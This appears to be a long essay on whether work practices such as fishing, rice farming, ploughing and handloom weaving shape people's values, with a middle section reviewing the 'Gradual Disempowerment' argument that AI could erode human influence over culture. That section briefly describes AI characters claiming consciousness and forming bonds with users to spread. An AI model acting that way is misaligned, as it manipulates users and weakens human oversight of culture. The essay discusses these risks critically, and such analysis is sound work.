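Newcomers to lake and sea fishing hardly differed in how often they competed. The gap widened with experience and became statistically significant at about 17 years. Among people who had fished for at least twenty years, 54.4 per cent of those at the lake competed, compared with 21.3 per cent of those at the sea. If the two places merely attracted different people, the gap should have been there from the start.

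Leibbrandt and colleagues, however, compared newer and older fishermen at one point in time rather than following the same people for 17 years. Experienced lake fishermen might therefore be more competitive only because uncompetitive ones quit early. The data give this little support, because lake fishermen who moved away or stopped fishing competed about as often as those who stayed (39.5 against 46.2 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance). Age alone is also unlikely to explain the results, since competitiveness rose with experience at the lake but fell with experience at the sea.

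In *Ode to the sea*, Gneezy, Leibbrandt and List (2014) looked for the other side of the same contrast by having 321 fishermen from these communities play games for sums that typically exceeded two days' income.

| Game | What the figure shows | Lake | Sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Share of own money sent to an anonymous partner, who receives triple | 28.7% | 40.0% |
| Trust | Share of the tripled money that partners sent back | 32.6% | 43.5% |
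| Ultimatum | Share offered to a partner who can reject the split | 27.9% | 39.8% |
| Donation | Share given to an orphanage outside the community | 38.3% | 45.7% |
| Public goods | Share paid into a pot that benefits a group of three | 35.4% | 41.8% |
| Stag hunt | Players who chose the option that pays best only if both choose it | 31.9% | 50.0% |

All six differences are statistically significant. The two groups took similar risks when they bet on a coin toss, so the sea fishermen were not simply bolder. When Gneezy and colleagues averaged the measures of sharing and controlled for age, education, income and sex, the sea fishermen were about six percentage points more cooperative. The sea fishermen played all the games in one session, starting with the trust game, while the lake fishermen played in two sessions months apart. This difference might have put the sea fishermen in a more generous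 mood when they were asked to give to the orphanage.

A separate study of fishing teams, *Where do social preferences come from?* (2015), provides similar evidence. The teams regularly divide an unpredictable catch among their members. How people shared in a laboratory game matched how they shared at work, and the match was closer for those who had lived with a sharing rule longer.

The researchers also tested women in the Bahian villages who did not fish. On both the lake and the coast, about 15 per cent of them chose to compete. In a later donation game, women from the lake gave 27 per cent of their money and women from the coast 24 per cent, which again was no real difference. The groups were small, with 66 and 54 women. Still, the result makes it more likely that fishing caused the differences between the fishermen, because anything else that set the villages apart, such as religion or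 parenting, should have affected the women too. It also suggests that values formed at work may not spread much to people who don't do that work. The women lived among fishermen, and many presumably married them, but they did not come to share their attitudes to competition or giving.

### Two state farms

The closest thing to an experiment on work and values came about by accident. In the mid-1950s, the Chinese government set up two state farms 56 kilometres apart in Ningxia, in northern China. Lianhu lies low enough beside the Yellow River to grow paddy rice. Most of Qukou lies 50 to 100 metres above the river, too high for cheap irrigation, so it grows wheat. The two farms have nearly the same temperature and rainfall.

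Talhelm and Dong (2024), in *People quasi-randomly assigned to farm rice are more collectivistic*, used the farms to test the rice theory of culture. Paddy rice takes about twice as much labour as wheat, and its farmers have to share water and often exchange labour. The theory is that this work makes people more collectivistic. Talhelm and Dong use "collectivistic" to mean bound by close ties and duties to particular people, not friendly to everyone.

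Officials paid little attention to who would suit which crop. When young people arrived in 1960 from Zhejiang, a rice-growing province, officials sent almost equal numbers to each farm. Of the 234 farmers whom Talhelm and Dong tested, only one came from a mainly rice-growing province. Hardly anyone had farmed either site before, so the settlers did not inherit a local farming culture. The two farms also belonged to the same state body and changed their profit rules within months of each other.

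The farmers did three tasks. In the first, they drew circles to represent themselves and members of their family, and the researchers measured how much larger they drew their own circle than the others. In the second, they imagined a business deal with a friend or a stranger who turned out to be honest or dishonest, and said how much they would pay to reward or punish that person. Someone who treats the friend better than the stranger for the same behaviour scores high on loyalty, which could also be seen as nepotism. In the third, they paired an object with one of two others. Someone who pairs a rabbit with a carrot is thinking about relationships, while someone who pairs it with a cat is thinking about categories.

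Rice farmers drew themselves smaller (r = 0.18), favoured friends more (r = 0.18) and paired more items by relationship (r = 0.15). The farm therefore accounts for only about 2 or 3 per cent of the variation between individuals, but the gap in loyalty to friends was about half the gap an earlier study found between students in Singapore and the United States.

Some of the results are fragile. When farmers drew their friends instead of their family, the difference was not significant, perhaps because several had trouble thinking of friends to draw. The difference in pairings appears only when the analysis adjusts for age, mother's education and other characteristics, or matches the two groups on them. Talhelm and Dong did not register their analysis in advance, and they recruited volunteers through the farms' division leaders. Most seriously, there are only two farms. If Lianhu once had an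 unusually good school or a domineering manager, the effect of that would look just like an effect of rice.

### A year without rice

Lianhu, the rice farm, began to run short of irrigation water in 2000. Since then, about a third of its farmers have switched to dryland crops each year. The farm applies this rotation evenly, so nobody chooses to stop growing rice. In the year of the study, 38.4 per cent of the participants from Lianhu had grown no rice.

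These farmers' scores were no closer to the wheat growers' scores, as they should have been if people's values depend on what they have been doing lately. The share of land a farmer had planted with rice that year predicted none of the scores, but living on the rice farm still predicted the same three. Talhelm and Dong conclude that the differences come from experience built up over years and from norms the community shares.

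This may be the most important finding in the literature for anyone worried about the loss of slow practices. If a community sustains the values, one person can stop practising and still hold them, but a few isolated hobbyists may be unable to preserve them after everyone else has stopped.

The finding only partly supports this. The farmers who grew no rice that year had grown it before and expected to grow it again, so each could have been relying on memory and habit rather than on the neighbours. The estimates are also imprecise. For all three measures, the margin of error includes an effect of one year's planting nearly as large as the whole difference between the farms, or larger. A farmer can probably skip a year of rice without a large change in values, but the rotation can't show what would happen if the whole farm stopped growing it.

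The women in Bahia belonged to communities with distinctive work but did not have the distinctive attitudes, which makes it harder to say in general that communities carry values. One possible way to reconcile the two studies is that a community may carry the values of a practice only among those who have taken part in it. Nearly everyone tested at Lianhu had worked on the land, whereas in the fishing villages the people who worked in the boats held the norm.

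Talhelm and Dong cite some evidence against such a narrow reading. Earlier studies found similar differences between rice and wheat regions among university students and Starbucks customers, few of whom have probably ever planted anything. But those regions of China differ in many ways besides their crops. The rice-growing south has more family clans, for example, and clans alone could have preserved the old loyalties.

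### Beliefs that outlived the plough

Researchers need a much longer record to see what happens when a practice ends. In *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013), Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn tested an idea the economist Ester Boserup proposed in 1970. Farming with a hoe suits women about as well as men, but ploughing takes upper-body strength and is hard to combine with minding children. In ploughing societies, men therefore worked the fields and women worked at home. Boserup thought that people in those societies came to see this arrangement as natural, and still did after most of them had stopped farming.

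Alesina and colleagues matched ethnographic records on 1,265 societies to a map of the world's languages to estimate how many people in each country have ancestors who ploughed. Among countries with similar incomes and farming histories, the share of women in the labour force was about 12 percentage points lower where everyone's ancestors used the plough than where nobody's did. Plough use accounts for only 6 per cent of the variation between countries in women's participation.

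Societies that already kept women at home might have been quicker to adopt the plough. The study therefore used soil and climate as a stand-in for a society's choice of tool, since wheat, barley and rye benefit much more from ploughing than sorghum and millet do. This method gave larger estimates than the simple comparison, but its results are not entirely reassuring. Land suited to sorghum and millet was associated with many more women in the labour force, but not with less ploughing. Such land apparently affects women's work in some way other than through the plough, and land suited to wheat, barley and rye might too.

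The children of immigrants provide better evidence about persistence. They grew up under the laws and in the job markets of their parents' new country, and probably few had ever ploughed a field. Yet among American daughters of immigrants, those whose ancestors came from ploughing societies were 4 to 6 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. In Europe, immigrants' children with the same heritage were 7 to 9 points more likely to agree that men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. Alesina and colleagues estimate that inherited beliefs explain 35 to 50 per cent of the plough's total effect. Some of this may come from living in neighbourhoods with many people of the same origin.

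Schooler and colleagues cite a parallel finding from the 1974 round of the American interviews, in which men from ethnic groups with a recent history of serfdom were more conformist than other men, even after allowing for their own jobs.

The values that persisted in both cases were the belief that a woman's place is at home and deference to a lord. Both came out of long, hard, skilled work on the land, but a defender of craft would not want to preserve either. If people still hold a value generations later, families have been good at passing it on, whether or not the value was ever a good one.

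### How long a delay?

These studies suggest that a practice can shape people within one working life and that some of its values can survive for several generations after it ends. But values from a lost craft probably wouldn't last as long as beliefs about gender. Alesina and colleagues say those beliefs persist because countries write them into laws on property and voting, industries grow up that suit them, and people find it easier to follow a rule of thumb than to think each case through. Every household has to decide who goes out to work, so people use the rule constantly. Hardly any law supports a joiner's care for the inside of a drawer, and a family with no joiner has few occasions to apply that care. If the Bahian women are typical, the last people who learned the trade might not pass the value on.

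Even then the loss would be slow. Someone who finishes an apprenticeship at 25 may live another sixty years. Most people surveyed ten years after a trade closed would have practised it or grown up around it, so the survey might show no change in values. Stable values in the first years after machines take over some kind of work are therefore weak evidence against the thesis. The thesis is also hard to prove wrong if it predicts no visible damage for decades, which is a problem for its defenders.

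The delay may also affect some functions of a source of values more than others. Parents can hand down a belief without the work that gave rise to it, but they can't so easily find out whether it still makes sense. While people ploughed, the belief that men belonged in the fields at least reflected something about the plough. Their descendants in offices kept the belief after that reason was gone. When a society loses a practice, it may first lose the ability to correct the practice's values, while the values themselves last for some time.

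Inherited beliefs can still change quickly when circumstances change. The share of American women aged 35 to 44 in the labour force rose from 25 to 46 per cent between 1950 and 1970, even though the country was settled largely by descendants of peoples who farmed with ploughs.

### Are these really values?

Pairing a rabbit with a carrot is a habit of thought. People don't organise their lives around it, and it has little to do with what they think is worth wanting. The circle task comes a little closer to measuring values, since it may reflect how important people feel beside their relatives, but it still involves no choice between things that matter.

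Talhelm and Dong have a good reason for using such indirect tasks, because questionnaires on which people rate their own collectivism often miss differences between East Asian and Western countries that show up in behaviour. The imagined business deal is the best of the three tasks for measuring values, because people have to choose between fairness and friendship. But the farmers had nothing at stake, and the largest difference between the farms was that rice growers punished the dishonest stranger more harshly, which could reflect loyalty to friends or suspicion of outsiders.

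The objection is weaker against the Brazilian experiments, where people gave up real money. But even there, some games measure expectations as much as values. A sea fisherman who sent one unit to a partner could expect about 1.3 units back, while a lake fisherman could expect slightly less than he had sent, so even a selfish sea fisherman had reason to send more. The gifts to the orphanage are better evidence of values, because the giver got nothing back and the experimenters turned away while he decided. Gneezy and colleagues also cite earlier research in which games of this kind predicted how much fishermen cooperated at work.

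The American interviews used direct questions about people's beliefs, and the plough study measured both what people said and whether women worked. These measures have different faults, but a link with work appears in all four bodies of evidence, so it is hard to dismiss the link as a product of odd tasks.

### What varied and what stayed the same

None of these studies compares slow work with fast work, or craft with other work. Rice and wheat both take a season to grow. Lake and sea fishermen both spend decades in the trade, and the 17 years before a clear difference appeared between them show the effect of long exposure to a way of working, which need not be slow. A busy sales manager who is free to decide how to work would score high on Kohn and Schooler's measure.

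The farming and fishing studies mainly compare people who differ in whom they work with and how much they depend on one another, while the American interviews compare people who differ in how far they decide things for themselves. The results fit the view that a long apprenticeship changes people mostly through the problems they face and the people they work with. They provide little evidence on the effect of the standards of excellence that MacIntyre puts at the centre of a practice, because no one measured whether better fishermen or farmers held different values from worse ones.

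This also means that values could change while a practice goes on. Suppose a powered winch let one person haul the nets off the coast of Bahia. People would still fish there and still need years to learn where and when to fish. But like the lake fishermen, they would not need a crew, and after twenty years they might be just as keen to compete.

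## Why might AI weaken the link between culture and human interests?

The crews on the Bahian coast share more than the lake fishermen do, probably because nobody there can haul the nets alone. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), the conference version of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that economies, states and cultures have likewise served people fairly well partly because they couldn't run without them. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of the paper's six authors, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". If AI takes over the work and the thinking that people do, that reason for serving them disappears, even if nobody means any harm.

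### What being needed does for people

The argument starts from the claim that all three systems mostly reward what people want. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as how they vote and what they buy. They also have influence because the systems can't run without them. A government that let its workers starve would soon run out of tax revenue and soldiers. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever had to do without it.

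AI that replaces human labour and judgement would weaken people's influence over the systems they live in. Strikers lose their leverage when machines can do their jobs, and voters lose some of theirs when elected officials can't understand what the government's AI systems are doing. Where a system already rewards something harmful, such as keeping people scrolling, AI can do it more effectively. Losses of influence in one area then cause losses in others, because money buys political influence and cultural change alters how people vote and spend. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence permanently, which they consider an existential catastrophe.

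Duvenaud thinks the danger remains even if every AI system does exactly what its operator asks, because companies and states that keep people involved will lose to those that don't. For the same reason, he expects investors to stop paying to train people.

### Ideas and their hosts

*Gradual Disempowerment* applies this to culture by borrowing from the study of cultural evolution. A cultural variant is any idea, practice, belief or value that people can copy from one another and that competes for their attention. Until now, every variant has needed people to remember it, use it and pass it on. Kulveit (2026), in *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, points out that this dependence limits recipes in ways cooks never notice. For example, no recipe for Black Forest cake is millions of words long or fatal to the cook.

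Cultural variants that help the people who hold them tend to spread, because those people do well and others copy them. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives craftsmanship as an example. This might happen in a fishing village, where people who insist on sound boats lose fewer of their neighbours at sea.

Harmful cultural variants can spread too, but a variant that ruins its community loses its carriers. Kulveit compares the Xhosa cattle-killing in southern Africa to a virus so deadly that it runs out of people to infect. In 1856 a young woman named Nongqawuse had a vision that the ancestors would return with better cattle and drive out the British if the Xhosa killed their herds and destroyed their grain. A cattle disease was spreading at the time, which made the vision easier to believe. People killed about 400,000 cattle, and a year later about 40,000 people had starved. As far as Kulveit can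 tell, nobody believes the prophecy today.

AI could remove this limit because it can create new versions of ideas, spread them and select among them without people. A virus that lives mainly in one species and occasionally infects another can be extremely deadly to the second, since it doesn't need that species to spread. Kulveit argues that if ideas come to spread mainly between AI systems, their effect on people will no longer limit how far they spread.

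The early examples are harmless. In May 2024, Google's AI suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off, advice that came from a joke posted on Reddit eleven years earlier. A journalist made the pizza and wrote about it, and AI systems were soon citing the article to recommend an eighth of a cup. Testing the recipe only helped it spread, because the systems that repeated it were unaffected by how the pizza turned out.

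*Memetic Capture* (2026), a policy paper that builds on this argument, explains why its advocates think AI differs from earlier inventions. The printing press and the recommendation algorithm changed how people took part in culture, but AI could in principle replace people in it. The paper defines "memetic capture" as a process in which AI displaces people from making and choosing culture, culture stops serving them, and they can no longer recognise what has happened. The last condition makes the process hard to study, because if people can still show that it is happening, it is not yet complete.

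People may still take part in culture long after their influence over it has shrunk. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies how people use AI assistants, predicts that human workers will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If these teams are more productive, but their work expresses values that people working without AI would not express, culture could drift even though a person signed every document.

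### When the helpful idea loses

An invented example shows how such a drift could happen without any change in people's judgement. The numbers are made up, and the model is not one that Kulveit and colleagues use. Let h be the share of a culture's spread that runs through humans, from 0 to 1. A variant's success is then:

h × (benefit to humans) + (1 − h) × (ease of spread by AI)

A helpful variant scores 1.0 for benefit to humans and 0.5 for ease of spread by AI. A rival scores 0.6 and 0.9.

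| Share of spread through humans (h) | Success of the helpful variant | Success of the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The rival scores higher once h falls below one half. People's ability to recognise what helps them is the same at the top and bottom of the table, but their choices count for less at the bottom. The rival's advantage also compounds if the scores give the relative number of copies each variant leaves per round. If h is 0.3 and both variants start with the same number of copies, the rival will have about nine times as many after ten rounds.

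The result depends on AI systems spreading the rival more easily than the helpful variant. If both scored 0.5 for ease of spread, the helpful one would stay ahead unless h fell to zero. A reader who commented on Kulveit's essay made the related objection that most of the world's ideas have never needed Xhosa hosts, yet they haven't evolved to destroy the Xhosa. Another reader replied that ideas which don't need a group should evolve without regard to its interests rather than against them. That could still do a lot of damage, because if the ideas that AI spreads most easily have no connection with what helps people, a culture with a low h will favour helpful ideas only by luck.

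Kulveit gives a reason to expect culture to become worse than indifferent to human interests. People still have money, votes and energy, so an idea that persuades them to use these to help it spread through AI should do better than one that doesn't. One of his examples is the belief that AI systems are humanity's rightful successors and should be given its resources. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025) suggests why this belief might appeal to people who build AI. They know the arguments that their work is dangerous but want to think of themselves as good, and the belief lets them see themselves as heroes. Kulveit adds that AI characters in unmoderated settings gain from claiming to be conscious and forming bonds with users, while AI companies have commercial reasons to discourage this.

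Kulveit intends this to explain how a belief could spread whether or not it is true, so it can't count against the belief. The same applies to his own side, where some people who warn about AI might hold their views because those views cast them as heroes, and their warnings could still be correct.

### Faster than the harm

*Gradual Disempowerment* makes a separate point about speed. Suppose AI never favoured harmful ideas over helpful ones, and only helped ideas be invented and spread much faster. The harm from a bad idea would still take as long to appear, because childhoods and friendships would not speed up. If a habit takes ten years to hurt people and they switch to a new one every year, they will have adopted ten habits before they learn what the first one did.

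Societies have usually had time to respond when people were drawn to things that harmed them. *Human empowerment in an AI society*, an essay that extends the thesis, gives the examples of tasty but unhealthy foods, which led to diets and exercise regimes, and addictive drugs, most of which societies later confined to medicine. It raises the question of whether there would be time for a similar response if large numbers of people quickly came to prefer AI partners to human ones.

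Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that a slow loss of influence, unlike a sudden takeover, gives people time to study the problem with the help of powerful AI. That seems right for harms that show up early in data. But no AI adviser, however good, can observe the adult life of someone who is now six, so the slowest effects would stay hidden.

The two problems also need different remedies. If a government made companies wait five years before releasing each new kind of AI companion, researchers would have time to look for harm, but the delay would do nothing about ideas that spread without passing through people.

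### How good was the old protection?

*Memetic Capture* calls culture's dependence on people a "weak but real guardrail". There is plenty of evidence that it was weak. One reader of Kulveit's essay mentions the toxic immortality elixirs that people in China took for centuries, and the very late spread of handwashing. In both cases the results came too slowly, or were too hard to trace, for people to connect them with the habit. The invented formula above assumes that people spread ideas in proportion to the benefit, so it overstates how well they select ideas.

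The guardrail also protects communities better than it protects the people in them. The belief that women belong at home outlasted the use of the plough by generations, in societies that flourished by the standards of population and wealth. Kulveit himself says that, among ideologies that last, the worst tend to direct their harm at other groups.

The Xhosa case supports his argument less than it seems to. A reader points out that the Xhosa now number more than nine million and are South Africa's second-largest ethnic group. The prophecy disappeared although the people survived, so the deaths of its believers can't fully explain its disappearance. Believers had expected the dead to rise and the British to leave, and anyone could see that neither had happened. In the terms used earlier, this looks more like testing than selection.

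How much AI would change depends on why bad ideas disappear. If they disappear mainly because their hosts die, that protection ends when the hosts are machines. If they disappear mainly because people see the results and change their minds, the protection could survive as long as people keep checking the results and can act on them. Another of Kulveit's readers notes that people can see that a neighbour who joined a cult is suffering, but have no such comparison when everyone on Earth holds the same belief.

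*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* (2026), an essay by a self-described newcomer to AI safety, objects that the thesis assumes society could think and function well enough to begin with. A society that was already bad at correcting itself would have less to lose and would struggle to notice any further loss.

### Hanson's drifting culture

In *Our Big Oops*, the economist Robin Hanson thinks the protection failed long before AI. He compares culture to a car that stays on the road only if the driver can correct its course faster than it drifts. In cultural evolution, the corrections come from having many different cultures and from the failure of those that go wrong.

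Hanson argues that three hundred years ago, selection among cultures kept their norms suited to survival. The world had hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures that were reluctant to change. Their surroundings also changed slowly, with the human population doubling about once in a thousand years. When a culture went badly wrong, war, famine or disease destroyed it and its neighbours took over. Since then, a few hundred national cultures have replaced the peasant ones, and a single elite culture now dominates the world. The world economy doubles in less than twenty years, cultures hardly ever die out, and people admire activists who change norms for reasons that have little to do with survival. Hanson thinks norms have therefore been drifting for over a century, and he considers falling birth rates the most plausible sign of it.

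Hanson's account of cultural drift makes an exception for behaviour that people can easily change on their own, such as technology and business practice, where he sees record innovation. A joiner can try a new glue and find out whether it holds, but can't alone make the trade respect careful work nobody sees, because that respect has to come from other joiners. On Hanson's account, craft techniques should keep improving while the shared norms of a craft can drift.

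*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* summarizes these steps, but its author admits to being confused by the claim that the drift is a problem. The confusion is reasonable, because a culture with few children may die out even though its members have exactly the families they want. Hanson answers that lineages that don't survive can't achieve anything else. That makes survival necessary for a good culture, but a culture could survive for a thousand years and be miserable throughout. Few people who worry about lost human values would accept more famine and war as the remedy, and Hanson acknowledges that the harm would be severe.

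Hanson and Kulveit describe nearly the same future but evaluate it differently. Hanson writes that AI would add to the selection pressure on cultures only if AI systems were free to evolve their own cultures, independently of human ones. He lists this among changes that might help, although he doubts that any of them would be enough. Kulveit sees independent AI cultures as the danger. Hanson judges a culture by whether it lasts and Kulveit by whether it is good for people, so evidence about how fast AI cultures evolve would not settle their disagreement.

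If Hanson is right about the past century, selection had already stopped keeping culture healthy before 2022. AI would then be at most part of the reason a culture stops serving people, and it would be a mistake to compare an AI-shaped culture with a healthy baseline.

### Who chooses what people want?

Davidson accepts that culture has so far had to keep people alive and productive, and that it might become more dangerous without that constraint. But he doubts people would lose control of it. Even if AI produces nearly all the songs, stories and arguments, people will still be the audience, and if they own most of the wealth, they will decide what gets made. Those who fall for harmful content will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy the people who flourish. In the invented example, h could stay high even if machines made everything, as long as people did the choosing.

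Kulveit replies to Davidson that economists usually treat preferences as given, whereas culture largely creates them. Whoever produces most of the culture therefore helps decide what the audience will want. For example, he says that people in India and Pakistan with almost no economic power run anonymous accounts that influence right-wing American politics on Twitter and even Elon Musk. Davidson answers that humans will own the AI systems that produce culture, so they will control this influence too.

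Human ownership of AI does less to keep culture tied to human interests than Davidson suggests, because a company that owns a content system may use it to make whatever sells. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* notes that the most advanced models need so much money and computing power that only a few corporations and states can build them. The power to steer culture therefore lies with organisations that benefit from directing it. This makes it less likely that machine culture will evolve with nobody in charge, but it does little to protect everyone else. Davidson thinks that extreme concentration of power among a few people is much more likely than the disempowerment of everyone.

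His argument about copying people who flourish is strongest where harm is quick and visible, as with someone who can't put down their phone. Such copying does little to protect values whose benefits are hard to see. Someone who cares how well the inside of a drawer is made looks no richer or happier than someone who doesn't, and may well be poorer.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, a sociological critique of gradual disempowerment, objects that the scenario leaves out resistance. Jedlička argues that feedback in such accounts always makes things worse, and that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas in reality people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, who argues that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

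The objection is fair to the paper but less fair to what Duvenaud has said since. He told Wiblin that he expects a lot of protest from people who have lost their jobs and have free time, and he thinks this will give governments a reason to restrict their freedoms. He therefore accounts for opposition but expects it to fail. Jedlička shows that outcomes outside the scenario are possible, but not that opposition would succeed. Public hostility to machine-made culture could keep human participation high for decades, or it could fade as children grow up with the machines.

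### Losing ground while getting richer

*Gradual Disempowerment* compares what human culture might become to Indigenous cultures in North America, which are lively but marginal. Their members make art, hold ceremonies and teach their languages, while other influences mostly shape the society around them. Similarly, people might go on writing novels and playing the pipes while the main exchange of ideas took place between machines.

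The comparison with Indigenous nations describes the possible result better than the process. Settlers and governments took these nations' land by force, and officials sent their children to boarding schools that punished them for speaking their own languages. The nations did not become marginal because people gradually preferred other stories. If anything comparable happened to humanity, it would look more like the violent takeover that Kulveit and colleagues set aside than like a slow loss of influence.

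Other groups have lost power relative to the rest of society and ended up better off. A duke in 1700 controlled a far larger share of England's wealth than his descendants do now, but they have antibiotics and central heating. Duvenaud, however, uses the English aristocracy to argue that people who own everything can still miss out on a new source of wealth. As far as he understands, the aristocrats became a little poorer in absolute terms while the country grew much richer. He admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't keep a small share of the machine economy forever. A small share of an economy hundreds of times larger than today's could make everyone rich. He worries about a later stage, when land or energy becomes scarce and letting one family have an acre starts to seem "criminally decadent".

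People could lose most of their influence over culture even while becoming very rich. Everyone can get richer at once, but a child has only so many waking hours, and listening to one voice leaves less time for others. One share of influence over culture can therefore grow only if another shrinks, so wealth may be the wrong measure where values are concerned.

A reader of Davidson's post offers a more hopeful comparison. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, whose ideas undermined it, because hardly anyone who flattered kings was as witty. Such talent was scarce, so the aristocrats had to accept the opinions that came with it. AI could make it plentiful. If people who want to keep humans in charge paid for only 1 per cent of AI-made content, that might be enough to make their content as entertaining as the rest, and audiences who preferred it could choose it. This would help people who already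 wanted such content, but it wouldn't help much if their wants had changed, which was Kulveit's point.

### Interests that culture made

The most problematic term in the argument is "interests." Kulveit begins his essay with the crosses on Alpine summits. No biological need explains carrying a cross up a three-thousand-metre mountain, so the desire to do it must come from culture. But if culture creates so much of what people want, it is hard to say that a new culture goes against their interests once they want what it offers. *Gradual Disempowerment* concedes in a footnote that culture itself shapes human interests.

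Kulveit expects disempowerment to feel fine to the people it affects, because they will have developed a culture that explains why it is good. If so, satisfaction surveys couldn't show whether disempowerment had happened, and critics of the thesis could fairly ask what evidence would count against it.

Some interests depend less on culture than others. Nearly everyone in every society wants to eat, avoid pain and see their children live, so a culture that led people to starve would be against their interests whatever they had learned to say about it. The argument is strongest for these interests and much weaker for crosses on mountains and well-made drawers, because people in many good societies have cared about neither.

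Duvenaud tries to avoid the difficulty by asking who decides. He doesn't claim to know which values are right, and he warns against assuming that moral progress will look like present values with the mistakes removed. He wants something like existing humans to stay in a position to choose, so that if they later hand the future to other beings, they will at least have endorsed it. This resembles the standard suggested at the start, that people can still notice and correct their mistakes about what matters. That standard doesn't settle which values to keep, but it does give a reason to object if people's values change in ways they could not have examined or reversed.

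### Where craft comes in

*Gradual Disempowerment* names craftsmanship as a helpful variant, but its reasoning depends on human participation, not skill. People who spent their days picking favourites from AI-made songs would be taking part in culture. Their choices would decide which songs spread, so h would be high even if nobody had served an apprenticeship for fifty years. Conversely, h could be low while thousands of joiners and pipe makers passed on their trades, if AI systems shaped nearly everything that the rest of the population believed. Someone could therefore accept Kulveit and colleagues' whole argument and see no special reason to save joinery, or reject it and still think that joinery forms people's values.

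Slowness is relevant only to the point about pace. A value that takes ten years at a workbench to acquire can't spread through a country in a week, so a society that gets many of its values this way has more time to see their effects. This is an inference from the argument, not a claim in the paper. Good values acquired this way would spread just as slowly.

Craftsmanship can also decline in a simpler way, without AI spreading any ideas. In the village that values sound boats, the value helps because careless villages lose people at sea. Once machines build every boat equally well, careless villages are just as safe, and caring about workmanship no longer gives anyone an advantage. In the invented example, the benefit score of craftsmanship might fall from 1.0 to 0.5. The rival's score is 0.6, so it would win even with h at 1, when every idea still spreads through people.

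That is a loss only if caring about workmanship gave the villagers something besides sound boats. If it didn't, they can stop caring without harm to their interests, much as other people stopped admiring saddle makers. If, as Crawford believes, the work also taught them to check their opinions against something those opinions couldn't change, they have lost a way of catching mistakes, and they won't notice because the machine-built boats are still sound. Factories took over weaving and other trades long before any machine could spread an idea by itself, so the history of those trades can be used to test this simpler route.

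## What happened to artisans' values when machines took their trades?

In 1780 about 37,000 people in Britain wove cotton on handlooms, most of them at home. By 1820 there were 240,000, and by 1860 only 10,000. No machine of that period could write a pamphlet or recommend a song, so any change in the weavers' values took place while only people passed on ideas.

### The handloom's good years and bad ones

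Hand-loom weavers owed their best years to mechanised spinning. From the 1770s, spinning mills produced large amounts of cheap yarn, and weavers were needed to turn it into cloth. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, calculates that between 1793 and 1817 weavers earned 93 per cent more than they would have if their pay had only kept pace with building labourers' pay since the 1770s.

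Hand weavers' high pay made it worthwhile to replace them. William Horrocks patented the first commercially successful power loom in 1802. It averaged 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, against about 65 for a good hand weaver. Allen explains that it could still compete because a new machine prepared the yarn for it, women ran it for lower wages, and a factory could keep it going for 12 to 14 hours a day. At first, then, mill owners gained more from cheaper labour and control over the working day than from better weaving.

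| Year | Handloom weavers | Power looms | Share of cloth woven by power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 37,000 | none | none |
| 1806 | 184,000 | hundreds | about 0% |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 10% |
| 1835 | 188,000 | 108,894 | 71% |
| 1850 | 43,000 | 249,627 | 97% |
| 1860 | 10,000 | 400,000 | 100% |

Weavers' pay collapsed long before their numbers did. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, put average weekly earnings at 240 old pence (one pound) in 1806, 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830. They connect the fall with the power loom, but power looms wove only a tenth of the cloth in 1820. Overcrowding must have caused some of the fall, since the trade was cheap to enter and people kept joining. The historian Duncan Bythell, whom they quote, calls the fall in rates between the 1790s and the 1830s "spectacular". By one estimate, a weaver earned forty shillings (480 pence)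 for four days' work in the good years. By the 1830s weavers were working 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week, for a small fraction of that.

Handloom weavers went on strike in 1808 and 1818 and petitioned Parliament for a minimum wage. In April 1826, during a depression, crowds in east Lancashire spent four days smashing power looms. According to the Open University's *'Alas Poor Weavers'*, they set out to destroy every power loom in the district without hurting anyone or damaging other property.

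### What weavers cared about

The historian E. P. Thompson wrote *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) partly to rescue displaced artisans from "the enormous condescension of posterity". The weavers he described prized independence, control of their own time, mutual aid and learning. Weaving districts had their own poets, botanists and mathematicians, and many workers belonged to friendly societies, clubs whose members paid into a common fund and drew on it when ill.

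Control of time is the easiest of these to document. In *Time, work-discipline and industrial capitalism*, Thompson quotes the diary of a farming weaver from 1782–83. He might weave nine yards on a wet day but wove less than three on the day his cow calved, and on other days he picked cherries, worked on a mill dam, or went to a Baptist meeting or a public hanging. Weavers, shoemakers, potters and cutlers commonly took Monday off, a custom they called Saint Monday, and made up the work later in the week. According to tradition, the loom went to a slow chant of "Plen-ty of Time" on Monday and "A day t'lat" (a day too late) on Thursday.

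Handloom weaving was an unusual slow practice because most plain weaving was easy to learn, which is why so many former spinners could take it up. If weavers valued independence, they probably didn't get that value from long training or high standards of cloth. They decided for themselves when and how to work, which is close to what Kohn and Schooler measured in American jobs two centuries later. The weavers' case is therefore better evidence about independent work than about craft in MacIntyre's sense.

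It is also hard to tell how much income handloom weavers were willing to give up for independence, because most had no factory job to turn down. In 1820 factory hands in the cotton trade averaged 124 pence a week, a quarter more than handloom weavers, yet hundreds of thousands stayed at their looms. The historian David Landes, whom Acemoglu and Johnson cite, attributed this to an obstinate refusal to trade freedom for factory discipline. But cotton factories employed only about 11,000 weavers that year and preferred to hire women.

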